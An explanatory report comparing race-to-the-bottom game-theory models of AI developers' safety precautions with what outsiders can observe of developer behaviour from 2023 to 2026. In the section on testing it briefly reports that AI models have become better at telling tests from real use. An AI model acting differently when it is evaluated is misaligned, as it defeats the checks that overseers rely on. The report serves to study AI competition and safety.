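# Do AI developers cut safety as rivals catch up? Race-to-the-bottom models compared with developer behavior, 2023–2026

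## What is a race to the bottom on safety, and how would one be recognised?

In a race to the bottom on safety, each competitor lowers its precautions because the others do or might, leaving all of them at a level that none would have chosen alone. The phrase comes from debates over American state law. If one state relaxes its pollution rules to attract factories, its neighbours may relax theirs to keep up, leaving every state with dirtier air and roughly the same share of factories as before. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to AI companies. A company can spend another month testing a new model for dangers, or it can release the model and take customers from a rival that is still testing.

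OpenAI's own Charter expresses concern that the late stages of AI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all listed as affiliated with OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would prefer. Researchers have built formal models to try to predict who will cut precautions and when. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the founding model, from 2016, as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

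Developers also have an incentive to maintain safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Theory alone cannot settle which incentive influenced developers more between 2023 and December 2026.

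### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B are equally far along with the same kind of system. Whoever finishes first earns 10, and the other earns nothing. Each can be careful, taking every precaution, or hasty, taking none. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, it finishes first. A careful company's system never causes a disaster, but a hasty company's system has a 40% chance of causing one, which would leave both companies with nothing. The average earnings are as follows.

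| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| **A is hasty** | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 3 |

The 6 is the prize of 10 multiplied by the 60% chance that no disaster happens, and the 3 is half of that. If B is careful, A earns 6 by being hasty and 5 by being careful. If B is hasty, A earns 3 by being hasty and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes both being hasty the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each company would earn 5 instead of 3 if both were careful. Their chances of winning are even in either case, so being hasty together only adds a 40% risk of disaster. Results like this are a central subject of game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes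 as the study of how rational players produce outcomes that none of them might have intended.

Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Write *a* for what a company earns when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone is hasty and *d* when both are hasty, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other being careful. Care is then the rational choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

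The two companies are in a trap, or a collective action problem, if each prefers *a* to *d* but care is irrational for both. In the table, care is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. But if the risk from haste rises from 40% to 60%, *c* falls to 4 and *d* to 2, and care becomes the better choice for a company that is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will take care too. Theorists disagree about which version is closer to the real AI race.

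The result also depends on the companies being evenly matched. If A were so far ahead that it would finish first even with every precaution in place, it would earn 10 by being careful and 6 by being hasty, so it would have no reason to cut precautions. The capability gap, written Δ in the formulas, is the distance between the leading developer and the next one. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close, because a small increase in speed can then change the order of finish, and a developer therefore gains more by cutting corners when its rival does not.

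The example simplifies a lot. Precautions come in degrees, so formal models replace the two options with a safety level, *s*, the share of possible precautions that a team takes, from 0 to 1. A company may also underinvest in safety unintentionally, or be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping to an agreement, and Askell and colleagues list both among the shortcomings of their table. They also concede that being first may be worth less than the argument assumes, since a later entrant can build on the leader's research, and that the race may have no finish line. The example also makes the strong assumption that a disaster is no worse for a company than losing.

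In a race to the bottom on safety, a company takes fewer precautions than it otherwise would because of what its rivals do or what it fears they will do. Low safety alone is not a sign of a race, since a company with no rivals could still neglect harms to outsiders if it doesn't bear the cost of them. Competition also doesn't always lead to a race. Drug companies, too, gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they haven't raced in a similar way is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

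### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American-owned ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta, which owns Facebook. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM). The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and those behind it are followers. Several of these companies, notably the Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The decision to release a model this way is weightier because the developer cannot recall it afterward.

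### What outsiders can observe

Race models predict the safety level and, through it, the hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. AI systems have caused harm, but no disaster of the kind in the models has happened. This is weak evidence about the hazard, because four years without a disaster would be likely even if the risk were high. The probability would be about 66% if the chance of a disaster were 10% a year, and about 96% if it were 1% a year.

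The safety level also cannot be measured, because it is a share of all possible precautions and nobody has a list of those. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that computer scientists cannot yet give assurances of that kind for AI. Outsiders can observe only safety effort, meaning the testing time, staff, money, computing power and binding rules that a developer devotes to safety. There are four kinds of evidence about this effort, and each has a weakness.

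The most regular evidence of developers' safety work comes from testing and reporting. Evaluators know how long they had with a model before its release (the testing window), and developers publish system cards, also called model cards, which report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. These dates and documents are easy to compare across companies and years, but they are a poor guide to how thorough the work was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", where performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and reports that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The results of red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can also change with the choice of testers, their instructions and their access to the model, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk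 is low.

Spending is closer to what the models describe, because in them safety and speed usually compete for the same resources. But safety spending is hard to measure, because developers keep much of the relevant information private and "safety" has no agreed definition. Training that stops an AI system from giving false answers makes it both safer and a better product, and a company can book the cost under either heading. Totals and shares can also move in opposite directions. If a safety team doubles in size while the company triples, the team is larger but makes up a smaller share of staff.

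Developers' written safety rules can be compared line by line. Many are set out in a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and what the company will do if a model has them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a document, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Frameworks usually centre on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger security and restrict how people can use the model. But a framework records only promises, which are largely voluntary, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *Second key update* (2025), observes that implementation can be mixed. A change of wording can also be hard to interpret, since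 a company may drop a rule because it has become inconvenient or because experience has shown it to be pointless.

The last kind of evidence is a decision to hold back by delaying a release, limiting it to selected users, or stopping work on a model. A developer can also hold back over a longer period through pacing, which means deliberately developing capability more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. These decisions deserve attention because the developer gives something up, but they are rare and the motives behind them are hard to establish. A company may attribute a delay to caution when it is short of computing power or the product is not ready, and it may cancel a project on safety grounds without telling anyone. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have more capable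 systems in-house than the ones they sell.

### What pattern would mark a race?

Political scientists have developed a useful test for races to the bottom among American states. In such a race, a state must relax its standards when its competitors' are laxer, but not tighten them when its competitors' are stricter. If states follow one another in both directions, competition could raise standards as easily as lower them. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, reviews several such tests. One, on the enforcement of mine safety rules, found the race-to-the-bottom pattern. Another, on the cost to industry of reducing pollution, found the reverse, with states responding to stricter neighbours and ignoring laxer ones.

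Studies of the same question in the same country can reach different answers when they use different data. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. The states clearly reacted to one another, but not in the lopsided way that the theory predicts. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later examined 35 years of enforcement in surface mining and air pollution and found the lopsided pattern. These researchers had dozens of states and decades of records. For AI there are about ten developers and four years, too few for the same statistical tests, so the evidence has to come from the timing and circumstances of particular decisions.

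A second lesson is that a regulatory race requires two conditions. Firms must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), a survey of research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, found that both conditions hold only rarely. The parallel conditions for AI would be that a developer gains customers, investors or a technical lead by taking fewer precautions, and that developers set their precautions with this in mind, but neither is self-evident.

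### Why the inference is difficult

A race to the bottom is defined by comparison with what the same developers would have done without competitors, which nobody can observe. All the frontier developers were already competing in 2023, so there is no group without competitors to compare them with. If one of them shortened its tests that year, it may have been under pressure from a rival, but it may equally have been short of money, or its managers may have concluded that the model posed little danger.

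When a developer changes its testing after a rival's launch, the dates alone cannot show that the launch was the cause, because regulation and the models themselves also changed between 2023 and 2026. In May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The European Union and California then adopted rules that require some disclosure about risks. Over the same period, models went from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks as agents, and older tests lost their value as most models came close to the maximum score.

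Selective disclosure also distorts the record. Developers know what problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, and they choose how much of this to publish. They have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, such as security and trade secrets. But critics can show that a developer broke its own rules only if those rules are public, so a comparison based on published documents may make the more open company look worse.

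For these reasons, a fall in effort does not prove that a race is under way, and a rise does not rule one out. A developer might cut its testing from 20 days to 5 but use automation to run six times as many checks a day, completing 50% more checks than before. Another might double its precautions while the number its models need grows fourfold. Its safety level would then fall by half, say from 0.6 to 0.3, even though every figure the company publishes had gone up.

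Internal messages showing that managers shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model would be stronger evidence than a trend in dates or budgets, because they would show the cause directly. A written rule that lets a developer relax its precautions if a competitor goes ahead without them would also be stronger evidence, but until someone invoked it, it would show only that the company had planned for the situation. Without such evidence, the most informative pattern would be a series of cuts to precautions that follow rivals' advances and grow as the capability gap closes, with no matching increase in precautions when a rival becomes more careful.

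## How does the founding model of an AI race work, and what does it predict?

The two-company table started both companies level and let each choose only between careful and hasty. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for any number of teams, unequal abilities and every degree of caution. It first appeared as a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. Much of the later work on AI races builds on it, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it foundational.

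*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that each team has a strong reason to finish first, even if that means skimping on precautions. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of an AI system that needs six months of extra work to make it controllable after the rest is finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work and still be first, but one with rivals close behind may lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. The 2013 model reduces this situation to a few variables.

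### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Taking every precaution instead of none therefore always lowers a team's score by one point.

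Only the winner's system gets built. With probability *s* it works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that affects every team. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins and avoids a disaster;
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival wins and avoids a disaster;
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's win is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper also notes that the disaster need not be the end of humanity. It could be an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, since that would also leave every developer with nothing.

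Enmity, written *e*, is what a team loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Suppose a company values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. It loses 1 if a rival wins and 10 in a disaster, so *e* is 0.1. A developer that thinks a disaster would be extremely bad has low enmity, even if it badly wants to beat its rivals. The two-company table corresponds to *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

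Precautions slow a team down, but it still has a selfish reason to take them. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that nobody would invest in safety if it brought them no benefit, even without competitors. In the model, a team that wins with no precautions (*s* = 0) gains nothing, because disaster is then certain. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it wins.

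The last variable, μ, is the highest capability a team can have. Each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Because full precautions always lose a team one point, μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only one. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat a fully careful team of the highest capability by taking just under half of the precautions.

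The points can be thought of as time. If full precautions would delay a system by six months, one point is six months, and a three-month lead is a capability gap, Δ, of 0.5. The same lead would be a gap of 3 if full precautions caused a delay of only one month, and 0.125 if they caused a delay of two years. Comparing a lead measured in months or test scores with the model therefore requires knowing how long full precautions would delay the system.

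### Why safety falls as the gap closes

The best-known result assumes public information, meaning that every team knows every team's capability. In this case, only the leader and the nearest follower matter. The follower is Δ points behind the leader in capability, and *s* is the leader's safety level.

To finish first, the follower must make up Δ points by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety level has to be below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below that, it wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, the chance that its hastier system works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent between the two when

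*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*).

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives Δ = *se*, and therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*.

The follower gains by overtaking if the leader is more careful than this, and does better by letting the leader win if it is less careful. The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without being overtaken, and chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

Take a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, so that Δ/*e* is 0.6. The follower's choice looks like this.

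| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's payoff if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A leader with a safety level of 0.8 would give the follower a reason to try to overtake, and would then have to cut its precautions to get back in front. At 0.6, the follower has nothing to gain from trying. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the teams could reach the same point without working it out in advance, if each kept trimming its safety slightly in response to the other's last cut.

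The follower ends up less careful than the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers the original model as a special case and gives the follower's safety as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is 0.3 in the example. That is lower than the leader's safety by exactly the gap, Δ, so the two scores are level and the follower is on the verge of overtaking. The follower doesn't build the AI, so its low safety doesn't cause a disaster directly, but it does limit the leader, which could be more careful without losing if the follower were more careful too.

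When the gap is zero, the leader takes no precautions at any enmity (*e*) above zero. When the gap is at least as large as *e*, the leader takes every precaution, even if the follower could still overtake it. For instance, with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower could beat a fully careful leader by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4. But it would then have less than a 40% chance of winning safely, which is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from the leader's certain, safe win. The leader can therefore be fully careful, because the follower also wants to avoid a disaster and does better by not overtaking.

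### What happens when teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for two cases in which teams know less. In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also raises the probability of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take every precaution if that figure is 1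 or more.

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Assuming that more capable teams get higher scores, a team wins if all *n* − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the higher chance of winning against the higher risk of disaster, as before, gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are therefore safer. A weak team can win only if all the others are weaker still, in which case they are probably close behind it, so even a small cut in precautions can decide whether it wins.

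With private information, a developer's safety depends on its own capability, so a strong team is careful even if a rival happens to be just behind. With public information, it depends only on the capability gap between the teams. Teams that are level will therefore take no precautions even if both are very capable, and weak teams may take every precaution if they are far apart.

### The probability of disaster

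The overall risk is the winner's chance of causing a disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
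| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the safety level with no information is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, μ is at the boundary between the two formulas, and both give a risk of 1/3, or 33%. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or 42%.

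Direct integration confirms the last figure. The gap between two such teams has the probability density (2 − Δ)/2, so small gaps are more likely than large ones. The risk at a given gap is 1 − Δ as long as Δ is below 1, and zero above that. The average risk is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = ½(2 − 3/2 + 1/3) = 5/12.

With private information, the better team's capability *x* has density *x*/2, and its risk is 1 − *x*/2. Integrating the product of the two from 0 to 2 gives an average risk of 1/3, as before.

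The formulas give the following risks for this case and several others.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

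These percentages are useful for comparing rows and columns, not as forecasts. Nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*, and the percentages are high partly because, in the model, a winner without precautions always causes a disaster.

As in the two-company table, the teams themselves would also do better if neither cut precautions. In the first row, if both always took full precautions, each could expect to earn 0.5 before knowing which would lead. With public information, each earns about 0.29 on average, because 42% of races end in disaster.

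### Why information can raise the risk

In the first row of the table, the risk rises as the teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a situation in which people would be better off not knowing something.

A team that has no information must choose its precautions for the average case, and on average a small cut doesn't help it much. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But a win is then worth only 0.9, so its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A team with information can recognize the cases where cutting precautions would raise its expected payoff. With private information, this happens when the team is weak, and with public information, it happens when a rival is close.

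As capability becomes more important (as μ rises), the risk falls much faster with private information than with public information. With private information, the risk comes from a weak winner. The winner is weak only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the risk comes from a close rival. Only one other team has to be near the winner, so the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/μ. In the two-team example, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% with private information, but only from 42% to 23% with public information.

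The advantage of having no information holds throughout, but the authors note an important exception to the rest of the ranking. When both enmity and μ are low, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. At low enmity, even a modest lead is enough for full safety if the leader can see it, whereas a leader that can't see its rivals has to allow for the possibility that one is just behind. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67. At maximum enmity and a μ of 1 or less, public and private information carry the same risk.

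The result also depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only if small leads decide the race, and safer when luck plays a large enough part. They also cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Both they and the original authors allow that knowing a rival is far behind can make a race safer, but their results differ on how often the reassuring cases outweigh the alarming ones.

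Transparency about capabilities can therefore help or hurt safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. They did not model what would happen if teams could see one another's safety work, which might well have a different effect.

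### More teams, less enmity

When information is public, adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(*n* + 1). With μ = 2, going from two teams to five reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.33 and, at maximum enmity, raises the risk from 42% to 67%. With no information, the risk rises more, from zero to 60%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous.

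The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know about each other. With private information, more teams make the race more dangerous if μ is low but safer if it is high. At high μ, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1% with private information, but raises it from 10% to 22% with public information.

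Bostrom gives another reason to worry about the number of developers, which the model leaves out because all its teams have the same attitudes. With more developers near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree not to. He also expects open publication of algorithms and code to bring developers closer together. If they all have the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data.

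Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, unless the risk is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues study a more specific proposal, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the model, this has the same effect as lower enmity because it narrows the difference between winning and losing. If every developer pledged half of the prize to causes it valued as highly as its own profits, an enmity of 1 would be equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. In the two-team example with public information, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%.

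"Racing to the Precipice" is less hopeful about changing μ, which depends largely on the technology itself. It suggests directing research toward approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage.

### What the model predicts

1. **The gap.** If developers know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks and more as its lead grows. Changes in the lead make no difference once Δ is larger than *e*. The follower takes fewer precautions than the leader. The model does not predict the lopsided pattern that political scientists looked for among American states, since a leader whose rival became more careful could afford to be more careful too.

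2. **The number of teams.** Precautions fall, on average, as more developers become able to compete for first place. The risk of disaster usually rises as a result. It falls instead if capability matters a lot and developers know only their own, because a weak team, which takes the fewest precautions, is then less likely to win.

3. **Information.** Developers cut precautions after learning that a rival is close, and add them after learning that it is far behind. If they know only their own capability, the stronger ones are more careful. Averaged over many races, knowing more about capabilities usually makes things more dangerous, but not when enmity and μ are both low.

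4. **Enmity.** Developers are more careful when a rival's success would cost them less, for example because they would share in the benefits. They are also more careful when they think a disaster would be worse, because both changes lower *e*.

### What the model assumes

1. **There is one race, and it has an end.** The first team to build the AI wins, and nothing that happens afterward matters. A series of product releases, in which the lead can change hands many times, doesn't fit this description.

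2. **There is one prize.** A team earns nothing from the systems it builds along the way. The winner's prize is also the same whether it finishes just ahead of its rivals or far ahead of them.

3. **Each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others.** Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game for this reason. The authors do describe a gradual ratchet, but they calculate only where it ends. A team can't reward a rival for restraint, and it can't start out hasty and become careful as its systems grow more dangerous.

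4. **Safety only slows a team down.** In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage, later one of Askell's co-authors, questioned whether safety and capability really pull in different directions. Customers might reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people might need to be safe in order to be useful. If so, some precautions would raise a team's score, and competition would encourage them.

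5. **The highest score wins for certain, and only the winner can cause a disaster.** The first part leaves no room for luck in research. The second rules out an accident during a losing team's tests.

6. **Teams make no agreements, and nobody regulates them.** Armstrong and colleagues say that coordination could move teams away from the Nash equilibrium when a race is particularly dangerous, but they do not model how teams would reach such an agreement or check that others were keeping to it.

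## What do later models say about who cuts safety, and when?

Later models relax several of the founding model's assumptions, but competition in them can still leave everyone with fewer precautions than they would all prefer. The models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and on whether fear of a disaster slows anyone down.

### A race with many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into *W* rounds. In each round, a company plays SAFE or UNSAFE, which correspond to the careful and hasty choices in the two-company table. A careful company pays a cost, *c*, every round. A hasty company avoids the cost and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. (In this model, *s* stands for speed and is greater than 1.)

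In each round, companies earn money by sharing a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, *B*. If a company rushes, customers may find out and abandon its product for that round, or a setback may wipe out everything it has earned. The setback hurts only that company, whereas the disaster in the founding model hurts every team.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 companies that race in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more. Some are always careful, some are always hasty, and others start careful and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round.

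The outcome depends on the length of the race. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is 10,000, a careful company needs 100 rounds, and a hasty one is 1.5 times as fast. Two careful companies share the prize after 100 rounds, an average of 50 each per round. Before setbacks, two hasty companies share it after about 67 rounds, an average of 75 each per round, while a hasty company racing a careful one wins the whole prize, an average of 150 per round. The averages below allow for setbacks and ignore the small market income.

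| Chance of a setback | Each of two careful companies | Each of two hasty companies | A hasty company against a careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At 60%, the companies are in the same trap as in the two-company table. At 20%, all the companies do better by rushing. At 90%, careful companies do so well against each other that the rest copy them.

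Write *r* for the chance of a setback. Universal haste leaves companies worse off than universal care if

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*,

but care spreads through the population only if

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 comes from comparing what a hasty company and a careful one can expect to win from two races, one against a careful rival and one against a hasty rival. The hasty company wins a whole prize in the first race and half a prize in the second, three times the careful company's total of half a prize. When *s* is 1.5, the trap covers setback risks between 33% and 78%. With five companies instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one hasty company, which then wins. These limits stay the same if companies copy their rivals. They also stay the same if a setback hits the rival too, because a careful company that has lost the prize has little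 left to lose.

In a long race, market income matters more than the prize, and the advice to regulators reverses. If the market is worth 4 per round, care costs 1, and customers have a 50% chance each round of discovering haste, a careful company averages 1 against a careful rival and 1.8 against a hasty one, whose customers often switch to it. A hasty company averages 1.2 against a careful rival and 1.5 against a hasty one, and setbacks lower both figures. Care therefore spreads however likely setbacks are. But if the chance of a setback is below one in three, the companies would earn more if they were all hasty, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

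That conclusion leaves out harm to anyone but the companies, because the model measures social welfare by their average earnings. The difference between short and long races implies that developers would take fewer precautions if they came to believe that a decisive prize was near, even if the gap between them stayed the same. Developers that expected to compete for customers for many years would be more careful, provided customers could detect and punish haste. Researchers have since tested versions of this game with human players.

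*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) changed which companies compete with each other in the model. Haste spread much less when a few companies had many competitors and most had only a few. Placing the companies on a regular grid, where each had the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. The leading AI developers mostly compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original set-up, so this finding gives little reason to expect less haste among them.

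### Luck, and what rivals know

Research involves luck, which the founding model leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/[1 + exp(−*md*)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is zero, the winner is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model turns into the founding one.

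The effect is clearest when two states are exactly level and know it. If one lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is enmity, so the state gains *m*ε*se*/4. It also loses ε/2, because its system is now more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, this gives the following safety levels.

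| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two level states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 100 | Over 99% | 0.02 |

The founding model's bleakest prediction, that evenly matched teams take no precautions, therefore depends on the assumption that a small lead decides the race. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting precautions, and even close rivals stay careful.

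Luck also changes the effect of information. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals. As decisiveness (*m*) falls, that danger shrinks faster than the danger from weak states that know only their own capability. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability (μ) of 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. The difference can be small. For the same values, the founding model's formulas, which describe the limit of very high *m*, give a risk of about 49% whether states know everyone's capability or only their own. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as those that know only their own.

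Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing missiles, and American intelligence also believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented this part of the arms race. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, gave the United States public proof of a close rival and a reason to speed up its own space programme.

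Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty narrowed, the United States spent far more and became more willing to take risks. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they are weak tests because they were chosen as illustrations, and the missile and space examples are mainly about speed rather than precautions. In the bomb's case, the outbreak of a world war also raised enmity at the same time as decisiveness.

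Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This version of the model bears on AI companies, which all test and release their own systems. Each state takes fewer precautions than in the basic model, because part of its safety depends on its rival's work. If both contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capabilities, their safety level is 45% lower than in the basic model, unless the basic model's level was already at the maximum.

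### When the follower is the greater danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when states deploy a new technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. A follower that is much less capable than the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, holds off on early deployment until it has caught up. A closing gap is therefore bad for safety in these cases, as in the founding model.

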